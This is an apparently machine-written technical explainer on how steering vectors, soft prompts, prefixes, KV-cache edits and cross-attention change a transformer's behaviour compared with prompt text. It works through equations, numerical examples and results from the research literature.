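# Steering a transformer with conditioning vectors or with prompt text

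## What do a prompt and a side-channel vector each change in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and updates those vectors layer by layer. Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that define its computation. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways to change a model's behaviour after this training by what they modify. Fine-tuning, which is further training, modifies the weights. Prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies the activations, the intermediate vectors the network computes before producing an output.

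A transformer can be steered with prompt text or with a *side-channel vector*, which is a vector that influences the computation without being the embedding of a piece of text. (The term is unrelated to side-channel attacks in computer security.) A side-channel vector is called a *steering vector* if someone adds it to a trained model's activations to change its behaviour, and a *conditioning vector* if the network learned to use it during training. For example, an image generator may take a conditioning vector that stands for the label "dog". Both a prompt and a side-channel vector can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for instance by making it write more formally, but they act at different points in the network.

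### One forward pass

Take a language model with 32 layers and the question "Why is the sky blue?" Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each, its *embedding*. The network then runs once from input to output, which is a *forward pass*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give formulas for every step. Slightly simplified, they come to this. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the activation at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^{0}$ the embedding. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own), and each block adds its output to the activation:

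$$\tilde h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = \tilde h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\tilde h_i^{\ell})$$

Each block in a transformer adds its output to the activation at a position instead of overwriting it, so the activation is a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream* and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but keeps the information one layer adds until a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this additive structure, because a vector from outside can be added as one more term, and the later layers process it along with the rest.

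Before a block computes anything, a normalisation step rescales its input. *Layer normalisation* takes an activation $z$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$, entry by entry:

$$\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant that skips subtracting the mean. Both versions discard the activation's overall length, so the strength of an added vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activation's. In an ordinary language model, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants after training, but in a network with *adaptive layer norm*, a conditioning vector determines them.

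Positions exchange information in the attention block. It has many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised activation at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a *query* $q_i$, a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$. It scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by multiplying $i$'s query with $j$'s key. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

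$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The sum excludes positions after $i$, a restriction called *causal attention*. One more matrix converts $o_i$ to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result to the stream.

The MLP block applies the same function at every position. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the MLP handles each position independently, while attention heads draw on the current position and all the preceding ones. So within a pass, an early token can affect a later one only through a key and a value.

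After layer 32, an *unembedding* matrix converts the activation at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Generation and the KV cache

A forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes.

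In causal attention, nothing at an early position depends on later tokens, so recomputing that position's keys and values would give the same numbers. The software therefore stores them in the *KV cache*, which saves a lot of computation. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the two phases of this process. In *prefill*, the network processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. Then, at each decoding step, every layer computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys.

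### The request as a sentence

Suppose the user wants formal answers and puts "Answer in formal English." before the question. The model processes those tokens once, during prefill, and caches their keys and values at each of its 32 layers. It does not process them again when it generates the 150th token of the answer. The instruction can affect that token only through attention, when heads put weight on its cached entries or on other entries that already carry its effect.

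The instruction also affects the answer indirectly, through other tokens. When it comes before the question "Why is the sky blue?", the question's tokens attend to it, which changes the keys and values cached for them. If the instruction comes after the question, the question's cached keys and values are the same as they would be without it, and only those from the instruction onwards differ. The instruction also acts through the answer's own earlier words, because once the model has produced a stiff opening phrase, later tokens attend to that phrase too.

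Since the softmax weights sum to one, the instruction shares each head's output with everything else in the text. If one instruction token has a score of 2 and three other tokens have scores of 0, the instruction's weight is $e^2/(e^2+3)$, about 0.71. With thirty other tokens at 0, it drops to about 0.20. Training can produce heads in which the weight drops less than this in long texts, but a head can at most output the instruction token's full value vector. The weight also differs between positions because each position has its own query. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) accordingly treats a prompt as a form of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token.

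### The request as a vector

We can instead delete the sentence and use a vector $v$ for formality. (Ostermann and colleagues list formality among the style traits researchers have controlled this way.) One common way to make such a vector is to subtract the average activation on informal texts from the average on formal ones. At layer 16, software replaces the activation $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$, the *steering coefficient*, sets the strength. It usually repeats this in every pass, for every new token.

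Inserting the vector after layer 16 adds no tokens to the text. Layers 1 to 16 compute what they would for the same text without the vector, but any computation from layer 17 on can change. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that a vector in the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once. An instruction in the prompt, by contrast, can affect later tokens starting with attention in the first layer.

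The addition does not depend on any query or compete with other tokens for attention. Its scale, $\alpha$, has no upper limit and can be negative, whereas a user can adjust a sentence's influence only by rewording it. The effect on the output still depends on how later layers process the shifted activation. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector can be used in many contexts, but that its effect on the next-token probabilities depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

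Like a prompt, a steering vector can affect later tokens through the cache, which stores the keys and values of a steered token from layer 17 up. If the software stops adding the vector halfway through an answer, those entries stay, and so do the formal words already written. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses this effect by applying existing steering vectors only over a short span that begins at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the control that steering throughout the answer gave. It even worked for the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. Steering therefore does not always require adding the vector at each pass, though that is a common choice.

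Prompts and steering vectors also differ in how much memory and compute they use. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that an instruction of $x$ tokens adds $x(d_k+d_v)L$ numbers to the cache, where $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the sizes of keys and values and $L$ is the number of layers. Each new token must attend over those extra entries. A steering vector has only as many numbers as the residual stream is wide, and each application takes one addition per number. Wu considers both overheads small in a long context.

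### Other routes into the network

A prompt and an added vector are two of several ways to feed a signal into a transformer. The table lists these ways from most to least similar to text.

| Route | What someone supplies | Where it enters | Does it take up positions in the text sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tokens | Words | The embedding table | Yes |
| Soft prompt | Trained vectors that match no words | The places where token embeddings would go | Yes |
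| Per-layer prefix | Trained keys and values | The attention block of every layer, beside the text's own keys and values | Only as extra entries in attention |
| Cross-attention | Vectors from another source, such as a second network that has processed an image | Additional attention blocks, which take their keys and values from that source | No, the source is a sequence of its own |
| Addition | A vector | The activations at one or more layers | No |
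| Scaling | A vector of multipliers | The activations, often at the normalisation steps | No |

Everything down to cross-attention reaches the answer through softmax weights, as the formal-English sentence did. Addition and scaling change the activation directly.

Soft prompts are a borderline case. They sit in the sequence, pass through every layer, and leave keys and values in the cache like any token, but people can't read or type them, and finding them takes training. Ostermann and colleagues class them with parameter-efficient fine-tuning because gradient-based training produces them, while Zhu and Zhu discuss learned prefixes alongside prompting. By the definition above, a soft prompt counts as a side-channel vector because it is not the embedding of any text token, though it works more like a prompt. A per-layer prefix amounts to a stretch of KV cache that no text produced.

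The two approaches can also be combined. Kang and Kim keep the instruction as ordinary text and multiply its cached keys by a factor of at least one. Attention scores depend on the dot product of query and key, so scaling up the keys makes positive scores larger and gives the instruction more weight in the heads that were already attending to it.

### Who can use which route

Anyone who can type into a chatbot can write a prompt, but the other methods require access to the model's internals or an interface that its operator provides. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that people who use models through an API have neither the weights nor the activations that steering needs. For GPT-5.5, only OpenAI could find steering vectors or offer them to users. Training soft prompts and prefixes also normally requires gradients through the model. Conditioning vectors are harder still to add, because whoever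 trains the network has to build them in.

With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the obstacle to using steering vectors is mostly software. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, does not let users read or change internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's plug-in adds this ability by letting the operator name a vector, a coefficient and the layers in a configuration file, and a single request can override these settings. A similar plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, takes steering vectors in a field separate from the prompt, and its developers ran it on models of up to a trillion parameters. A server processes tokens from many users' requests in one forward pass, so the plug-in has to identify which tokens belong to each request and add the vector only to those, a step that prompts do not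 require.

A few hosted services spare the user even that. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, a user can upload a vector together with a model, a layer and a default strength. Its documentation gives the example of a "dinosaurs" vector for layer 20 of a small Gemma model, sent with a request for a one-sentence story. The service returns answers with and without steering. Such access lasts only as long as the operator maintains it. The interpretability company Goodfire opened a hosted service for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B that let customers work with the models' internal features. In February 2026, a note on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced that the company was deprecating its demo interface and API.

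## How do vectors work when the model reads them through attention?

Soft prompts, trained prefixes, KV-cache edits and cross-attention all supply or change the keys and values that attention heads read. The softmax that turns attention scores into weights determines much of what each method can and cannot do.

### Soft prompts and trained prefixes

With a soft prompt of $m$ vectors, the network receives

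$$(s_1,\dots,s_m,\;e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n))$$

where each $s_r$ is a free vector as wide as an embedding and $e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n)$ are the embeddings of the user's text. Training leaves the model's weights frozen and adjusts only the vectors, by gradient descent, to make the desired answers $y$ more probable:

$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_m}\ \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_m,\,x,\,y_{<t})$$

In a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, twenty such vectors come to 81,920 trained numbers.

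Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained keys and values directly, at every layer. If $\hat k_r$ and $\hat v_r$ are the trained key and value at prefix position $r$, a head's output at text position $i$ becomes

$$o_i'=\frac{\sum_{r\le m}\exp(q_i\cdot\hat k_r/\sqrt d)\,\hat v_r+\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)\,v_j}{\sum_{r\le m}\exp(q_i\cdot\hat k_r/\sqrt d)+\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

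The prefix for a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters had about 250,000 parameters. Training them directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix through an MLP, which they discarded after training. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) attributes much of the method's performance to generating the prefix this way, because it gives the prefix's keys and values a shared structure.

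Any text prompt is also a soft prompt, with each $s_r$ set to a real token's embedding. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that any soft prompt at the start of the text is also a prefix, since one can copy the keys and values that the frozen model would compute for it. The copies are correct for every input because causal attention prevents positions before the user's text from attending to it. If the soft prompt came after the text, its keys and values in deeper layers would depend on that text, and no fixed set could replace them.

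Li and Liang tested part of this ordering on GPT-2 Medium, with the task of turning a restaurant's data into a sentence. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references. Soft prompts, which train only the input embeddings, scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. Li and Liang therefore ranked the full prefix as more expressive than soft prompts. They ranked discrete prompts lowest without measuring them in this comparison, because the embeddings of real words are only some of the vectors that training could choose. The full prefix also had far more trained parameters than the soft prompts, so the result does not show how much of its advantage came from having vectors at every layer and how much from its size, although doubling the soft prompt from ten vectors to twenty did not improve the score.

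### What a prefix cannot change within a layer

Prefixes have a structural limit, which Petrov and colleagues derived. Take one head and a prefix of one vector. For the token at position $i$, let $e_j$ be the exponentiated score of content token $j$, $Z$ the sum of these over the content, and $p$ the exponentiated score of the prefix. Without the prefix, token $j$ gets the weight $a_{ij}=e_j/Z$. With it, the numerator stays the same and only the denominator grows:

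$$a'_{ij}=\frac{e_j}{Z+p}=(1-w_i)\,a_{ij},\qquad w_i=\frac{p}{Z+p}$$

The head's output is then a mixture of its old output and the prefix's value:

$$o_i'=(1-w_i)\,o_i+w_i\,\hat v$$

Suppose two content tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix with a score of 4 takes a weight of 0.5 and leaves them 0.375 and 0.125, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1. If the two tokens have values of 2 and 6 (single numbers, for simplicity), the output without the prefix is 3. With a prefix value of 10, the output becomes $0.5\times3+0.5\times10=6.5$. Changing the prefix could change this output, but it couldn't make the head give more weight to the second token than to the first.

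The bias has the same direction, $\hat v$, for every input, and the content affects only its strength, $w_i$. A prefix of $m$ vectors can push the output towards any mixture of its $m$ values, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly used this freedom, since the split of attention among prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) compares prefix tuning to a gated adapter, a small trained module whose output modifies the network's own, with the gate setting how much of each to use. Since $w_i$ is never exactly zero, a prefix always changes the original output a little. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes prefix tuning as an extension of the network that does not start from the pretrained model. *LoRA*, by contrast, trains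 small low-rank corrections to the weight matrices, which can start at zero.

The derivation assumes that the activations entering the layer are fixed. This holds for the content tokens in the first layer, so the derivation also applies to ordinary prompts there. For example, placing "Answer in formal English." before a question cannot change the relative attention the question's tokens give one another in that layer.

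To see whether the limit matters, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

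A prefix did much better at selecting a skill that the network already had. The researchers trained a one-layer network with four heads on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the network did each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix for a given task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper network trained on the same mixture, a twelve-vector prefix even produced a new combination, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on an unrelated task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer network, such a prefix scored 0% on that unrelated task, while LoRA with the same number of trained parameters reached 92%, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters.

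### Why later layers can attend differently

The second layer computes its queries and keys from activations that the first layer's prefix has already shifted. Leaving out residual connections, MLPs and normalisation, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ in that layer is proportional to

$$\big(w_i\hat v+(1-w_i)o_i\big)^{\top} H\,\big(w_j\hat v+(1-w_j)o_j\big)$$

where the matrix $H$ combines the second layer's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives a term in which $\hat v$ meets $o_j$. This term differs from one content token to the next, so it can change how attention divides among them.

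A first-layer prefix can even reverse which of two content tokens gets more attention, as a small example shows, again with single numbers and $H=1$. Without the prefix, the first layer outputs 1 at the attending position, and 2 and 1 at the two content tokens. The scores are 2 and 1, so the first token gets 73% of the attention that the two share. Adding a prefix with value $-3$ that takes half the weight everywhere changes the three outputs to $-1$, $-0.5$ and $-1$. The scores become 0.5 and 1, and the first token's share falls to 38%.

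Petrov and colleagues still expected deep networks to have limits, because each new term depends on the content at only one position, and the vectors cannot change $H$, which compares pairs of positions, as fine-tuning can. But their experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and they did not determine how far the limits apply to large language models.

### Prefixes as lookup tables

A prefix can steer a model without redirecting attention among content tokens if it can hold the answers itself. Petrov and colleagues proved this for a specially built transformer that reads one token and produces one token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible mappings from input to answer. A one-token text prefix can select at most three of them, while a single free vector can select any of them because its entries can list the answers. Real models have some of this extra capacity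 too. In LLaMA-7B, trying all 32,000 vocabulary tokens as the one text token gave 24,426 different completions, while a partial search over one soft vector found 46,812.

In a follow-up, the same group proved that some transformers can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function when given the right prefix. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), reports that one attention head is enough if depth grows linearly with sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a construction with only eight layers and short prompts, but the first layer requires an unusual activation function. These theorems do not contradict the one-layer limit, because the constructed networks never need to change their attention among content tokens.

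Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that even without pretraining, a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt for each function. Their construction imitates kernel regression, a statistical method that estimates a function at a point by averaging known values nearby, giving closer ones more weight. An attention head already computes a weighted average, so Hsu and Lai solve linear equations for prompt vectors that make the attention weights fall off with distance as kernel regression requires. Greater accuracy requires more resources, which they express as a trade-off between the size of the prompt vectors, their number and the width of the network.

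Other theorems limit what a prompt can make a transformer memorise. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset that no soft prompt can make a single transformer layer with fixed weights memorise, because two of the examples share a token, which ties their outputs together. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), the number of separate items a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length.

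Even if a good prefix exists, training may not find it, and a model trained on text may not be able to use it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefixes trained for classification on a GPT-2 with random weights did barely better than always guessing the most common label. The sorting experiments are probably a better guide to real language models than the existence proofs, though they too are far from a model of useful size.

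### Competition between prefix and input

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, disputed the idea that prefix tuning fails on modern language models because it cannot change attention patterns. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and examined attention in its last layer, removing the prefix's share and rescaling the rest. Attention among the real tokens had changed considerably, though they mapped it for only two test inputs. This is compatible with the derivation above, since the inputs to the last layer are not fixed, but it weakens the limit as an explanation of poor results in deep networks. For broader evidence, they compared the internal representations of Qwen2.5-3B with and without a prefix, using a similarity index where 1 means a perfect match. The index fell from 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors to 0.80 with 64. LoRA left it at 0.998 yet gave better accuracy,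 so the prefixes' lower accuracy was evidently not due to too little internal change.

They attribute this to the shared softmax, under which no prefix length suits both short and long texts. In the example with scores of 3 and 1, a prefix with a score of 4 took half the weight. If the text becomes ten times longer at the same average score, the content's total rises from 4 to 40 and the prefix's share drops to 4/44, or about 9%. If the text stays short but the prefix grows to ten such vectors, the prefix takes about 91% and leaves only 9% for the input.

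The remedy of Wang and colleagues takes the prefix out of the softmax:

$$o_i'=o_i+\phi(q_i)^{\top}M$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function and $M$ is a trained matrix, so the added term still depends on the query but no longer takes attention weight from the text. Wang and colleagues compared methods after training on one example per class. With LLaMA2-7B-Chat, accuracy at labelling emotions was 5.6% for ordinary prefix tuning, 36.2% for LoRA and 45.2% for the new method. On questions about dates, the figures were 21.3%, 67.4% and 71.2%. These gains fit their explanation, but they could also arise because $M$ is more flexible than the prefix it replaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the parts of the design separately.

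### Hard tokens against soft prefixes

Coin flips allow an exact comparison of text-like prompts with soft ones, because the best possible prediction is known. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained a small transformer on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best predictor for these sequences gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. They then froze the network and searched for a six-token prefix that would make it predict flips of a single coin known to have a 20% chance of heads.

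The researchers tried all 64 possible hard-token prefixes, and none reached the optimum, probably because six flips can't hold the prediction at the right value. A network that knew the coin would keep predicting a 20% chance of heads. Under the formula, five tails and one head give $2/8$, or 25%, and six tails give 12.5%. Six flips are also weak evidence, so the next real flips still move the prediction. After five tails and one head, for example, one more head raises it to 33%. Six soft vectors, trained as embeddings, did reach the optimum. With them, the network remained accurate for the 50 flips used in training and lost only a little accuracy by flip 200.

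Genewein and colleagues then changed the target to a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Soft prefixes improved the predictions, but no prefix reached the optimum, even with 25 soft vectors. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached it. The researchers explain the prefixes' failure by treating the network as a Bayesian predictor that updates its estimate of the coin with each flip. If the predictor starts from a uniform distribution over coins, any sequence of flips leads to a distribution with one peak, but the mixture requires two. This argument covers only hard tokens, because a soft vector is not a possible flip. The failure of soft prefixes is an experimental finding about this network.

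Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prefixes on transformers with random weights and came close to the optimum for randomly drawn coins, which agrees better with Hsu and Lai's theorem than the GPT-2 result does. However, accuracy fell quickly beyond the 50 flips used in training. They expect soft prompts to beat hard ones in large language models too. One reason for caution is that their network had only two tokens, heads and tails, but embeddings of 128 numbers, while large language models have more tokens in their vocabularies than numbers in each embedding.

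Theory for hard prompts in general is recent. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given transformer has a text prompt of reasonable length that solves a given task to a given accuracy, even if the task is a single question and answer. No efficient method is known for problems of this kind. The paper also proves that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers when the answers may be arbitrarily long.

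A prompt can be too short or too long, for much the same reason as in the argument about prefixes. Yu and colleagues show that if an answer is far longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence on the later tokens fades. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the question's influence fades, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems in some transformers. These results describe limits, not the lengths at which the problems begin in a particular model. Chatbots with system prompts of thousands of tokens do not give everyone the same answer, so the prompt length at which the question's influence fades must be high for them.

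Some of these limits don't apply to soft prompts, because their vectors can take any value. Yu and colleagues note that the theorems showing prompting is universal mostly concern soft prompts or purpose-built networks, so those theorems don't conflict with their own.

### Editing the KV cache

A prefix adds entries to the cache, but software can also change the entries that are already there. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, do this once, after prefill and before the model writes anything. At one token position and at each layer $\ell$, they replace the cached key and value with

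$$k_\ell^{*}=k_\ell+c^k S_\ell^k,\qquad v_\ell^{*}=v_\ell+c^v S_\ell^v$$

Computing $S^k$ and $S^v$ requires no gradient training. The model is run on pairs of prompts, where the worked examples in one prompt include step-by-step reasoning and those in the other give only the final answer. $S^k$ and $S^v$ are the average differences between the two prompts' cached entries at the last token. The strengths $c^k$ and $c^v$ also require no gradient training and are chosen by trying several values.

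Changing the value at position $j$ adds $a_{ij}c^vS^v$ to the output at position $i$ and leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged, so the push is proportional to the attention that position $j$ receives. Changing the key multiplies that position's exponentiated score by a factor that depends on the query. This can reverse which of two tokens receives more attention, which a prefix cannot do. For example, if the exponentiated scores are 3 and 1, multiplying the second by 6 gives weights of one third and two thirds. Kang and Kim's scaling of an instruction's cached keys works the same way.

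Belitsky and colleagues tested cache steering on six small models, with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters, and four reasoning benchmarks. When the models always chose the most probable next token, cache steering was more accurate than adding a steering vector to activations in 19 of the 24 pairings of model and benchmark, and more accurate than a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning in 13. The results varied a lot by benchmark. On science questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.3% unaided, 77.1% with the prompt and 79.3% with cache steering. On grade-school mathematics, the prompt raised the same model's score from 68.5% to 71.6%, but cache steering lowered it slightly, to 67.2%.

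They attribute the method's stability to the network not reprocessing cached entries. A vector added to an activation passes through all the later layers, and adding it again at every token can compound the effect. An edited cache entry stays fixed, although the tokens that read it still carry its influence forward.

Editing keys can make the output incoherent. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), changing both keys and values at a strength of 1 reduced coherence to 27%. Changing only the values worked, and the middle third of the layers produced the full effect. Many models rotate each key, but not each value, by an angle that depends on its position, so a key difference measured at one position may not fit another. Position also mattered when joining caches. When the experimenters computed caches for separate passages and put them end to end, Qwen3-8B answered 78.0% of 200 questions correctly,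 against 84.5% with the positions corrected.

*Memory Inception* (2026) keeps the existing entries unchanged and adds new ones computed from text. Within a layer, such entries act like a prefix, so they reduce attention to every part of the content by the same factor.

### Cross-attention to outside vectors

Cross-attention gives outside vectors a softmax of their own. Suppose another source supplies $c_1,\dots,c_M$, for example one vector per word of a caption or per patch of an image. An additional attention block computes

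$$u_i=\sum_{r=1}^{M} b_{ir}\,W_V c_r,\qquad b_{ir}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot W_K c_r/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp(q_i\cdot W_K c_l/\sqrt d)}$$

and adds $u_i$, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream. Training has to fit the block's matrices, and often the network that produces the $c_r$ as well, so this route is usually part of a model's original design. BART, the summarisation model in Li and Liang's experiments, uses it to let the part that writes the summary read the encoded article. Some image generators and decision-making models receive their conditioning signals in the same way.

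The weights $b_{ir}$ sum to one over the outside vectors alone, so a longer text does not dilute the signal, and the signal takes no weight from the text. This avoids the competition that Wang and colleagues describe.

With several outside vectors, each position can read a different mixture of them. If there is only one, the softmax has a single entry, whose weight is always 1, so $u_i=W_Vc_1$ for every query and the block adds the same vector at every position.

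## How do vectors work when they are added to or multiplied into activations?

Additive steering can put the same vector at every position without an extra attention block. At a chosen layer, software replaces the activation at each chosen position $i$:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i+\alpha v$$

Multiplicative conditioning multiplies each entry of an activation by a factor that the network computes from a conditioning vector. This changes what later blocks compute in a different way than adding a vector does.

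### What the next layer does with an added vector

Every later attention and MLP block reads the added vector from the residual stream. In an MLP block, the first weight matrix $W_1$ turns the addition into a constant shift, $\alpha W_1v$, in the inputs of the hidden units. The units are non-linear, so the shift's effect on their outputs differs between tokens. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A shift of $+1$ changes the unit's input from $-3$ to $-2$ on one token, which leaves the output at zero, but from 2 to 3 on another, which raises the output by 1.

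For attention, leave out normalisation and position encoding at first, and suppose that the software adds $v$ at every position. A head's three matrices turn the addition into constant shifts: $\delta_q=W_Qv$ in every query, $\delta_k=W_Kv$ in every key and $\delta_v=W_Vv$ in every value, each multiplied by $\alpha$. The score that position $i$ gives position $j$ becomes

$$\frac{(q_i+\alpha\delta_q)\cdot(k_j+\alpha\delta_k)}{\sqrt d}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j+\alpha\,\delta_q\cdot k_j+\big(\alpha\,q_i\cdot\delta_k+\alpha^2\,\delta_q\cdot\delta_k\big)}{\sqrt d}$$

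The terms in the large bracket all come from the shift in the keys, and none of them depends on $j$, so together they change all of position $i$'s scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) likewise proved that removing the constant that some transformers learn to add to their keys has no effect.

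The shift in the query does not cancel, because $\delta_q\cdot k_j$ differs from one key to the next. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, express its effect as a change in the ratio between the weights of two positions $j$ and $m$:

$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a'_{im}}=\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\delta_q\cdot(k_j-k_m)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The shift in the values passes through whole, since the weights sum to one:

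$$o_i'=\sum_j a'_{ij}\,v_j+\alpha\,\delta_v$$

The two tokens from the earlier example have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 2 and 6, which give an output of 3. No prefix could change the 3 to 1 ratio between their weights within the layer. If each unit of $\alpha$ raises the second token's score by 0.5 relative to the first, and $\delta_v$ is 0.5, then with $\alpha=1$ the weights become 0.65 and 0.35 and the output is about 3.9. With $\alpha=4$ the weights become 0.29 and 0.71 and the output is about 6.8. The value term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the ratio of the weights changes exponentially.

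Torop and colleagues also prove that adding a vector to the input of an attention block is equivalent to adding the matching vectors to its queries and values at the same strength. When they gave queries and values separate coefficients in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the query coefficient could go three to eight times higher than the value coefficient before the models' answers degraded. The limit for the attention input was close to the limit for values, so when queries and values share one coefficient, the values limit how far the queries can be shifted. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, Llama was 84.4% accurate with query steering and 79.0% accurate with value steering. When Llama wrote its own answers, 65.8% were true and informative with query steering and 83.1% with value steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering works better when the right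 answer is already in the prompt for the model to attend to.

Changing the attention pattern can also damage the model's other abilities. *Don't Lose Focus* found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Adding vectors to the queries moved attention from those tokens to less informative ones, and the shift grew with steering strength. Removing every large effect on attention also removed most of the steering effect. Blocking only shifts from the important tokens to the rest kept over 95% of the steering effect and cut the loss of other abilities by a factor of five to seven.

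Those vectors could act only through attention weights. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) tested vectors added to the residual stream on one behaviour, refusal. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values removed about 9% of the steering effect on average, while holding attention's value vectors fixed in the same way removed 64%.

### Partial steering and rotary encoding

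The key shift cancels only if every key has it. If steering applies to only some positions, those positions gain or lose attention as a group, by a factor that depends on the query. The value shift reaches position $i$ in proportion to the attention $i$ gives the steered positions, so if they get 40% of the weight, $i$ receives 40% of $\alpha\delta_v$. The query at $i$ shifts only if $i$ is steered.

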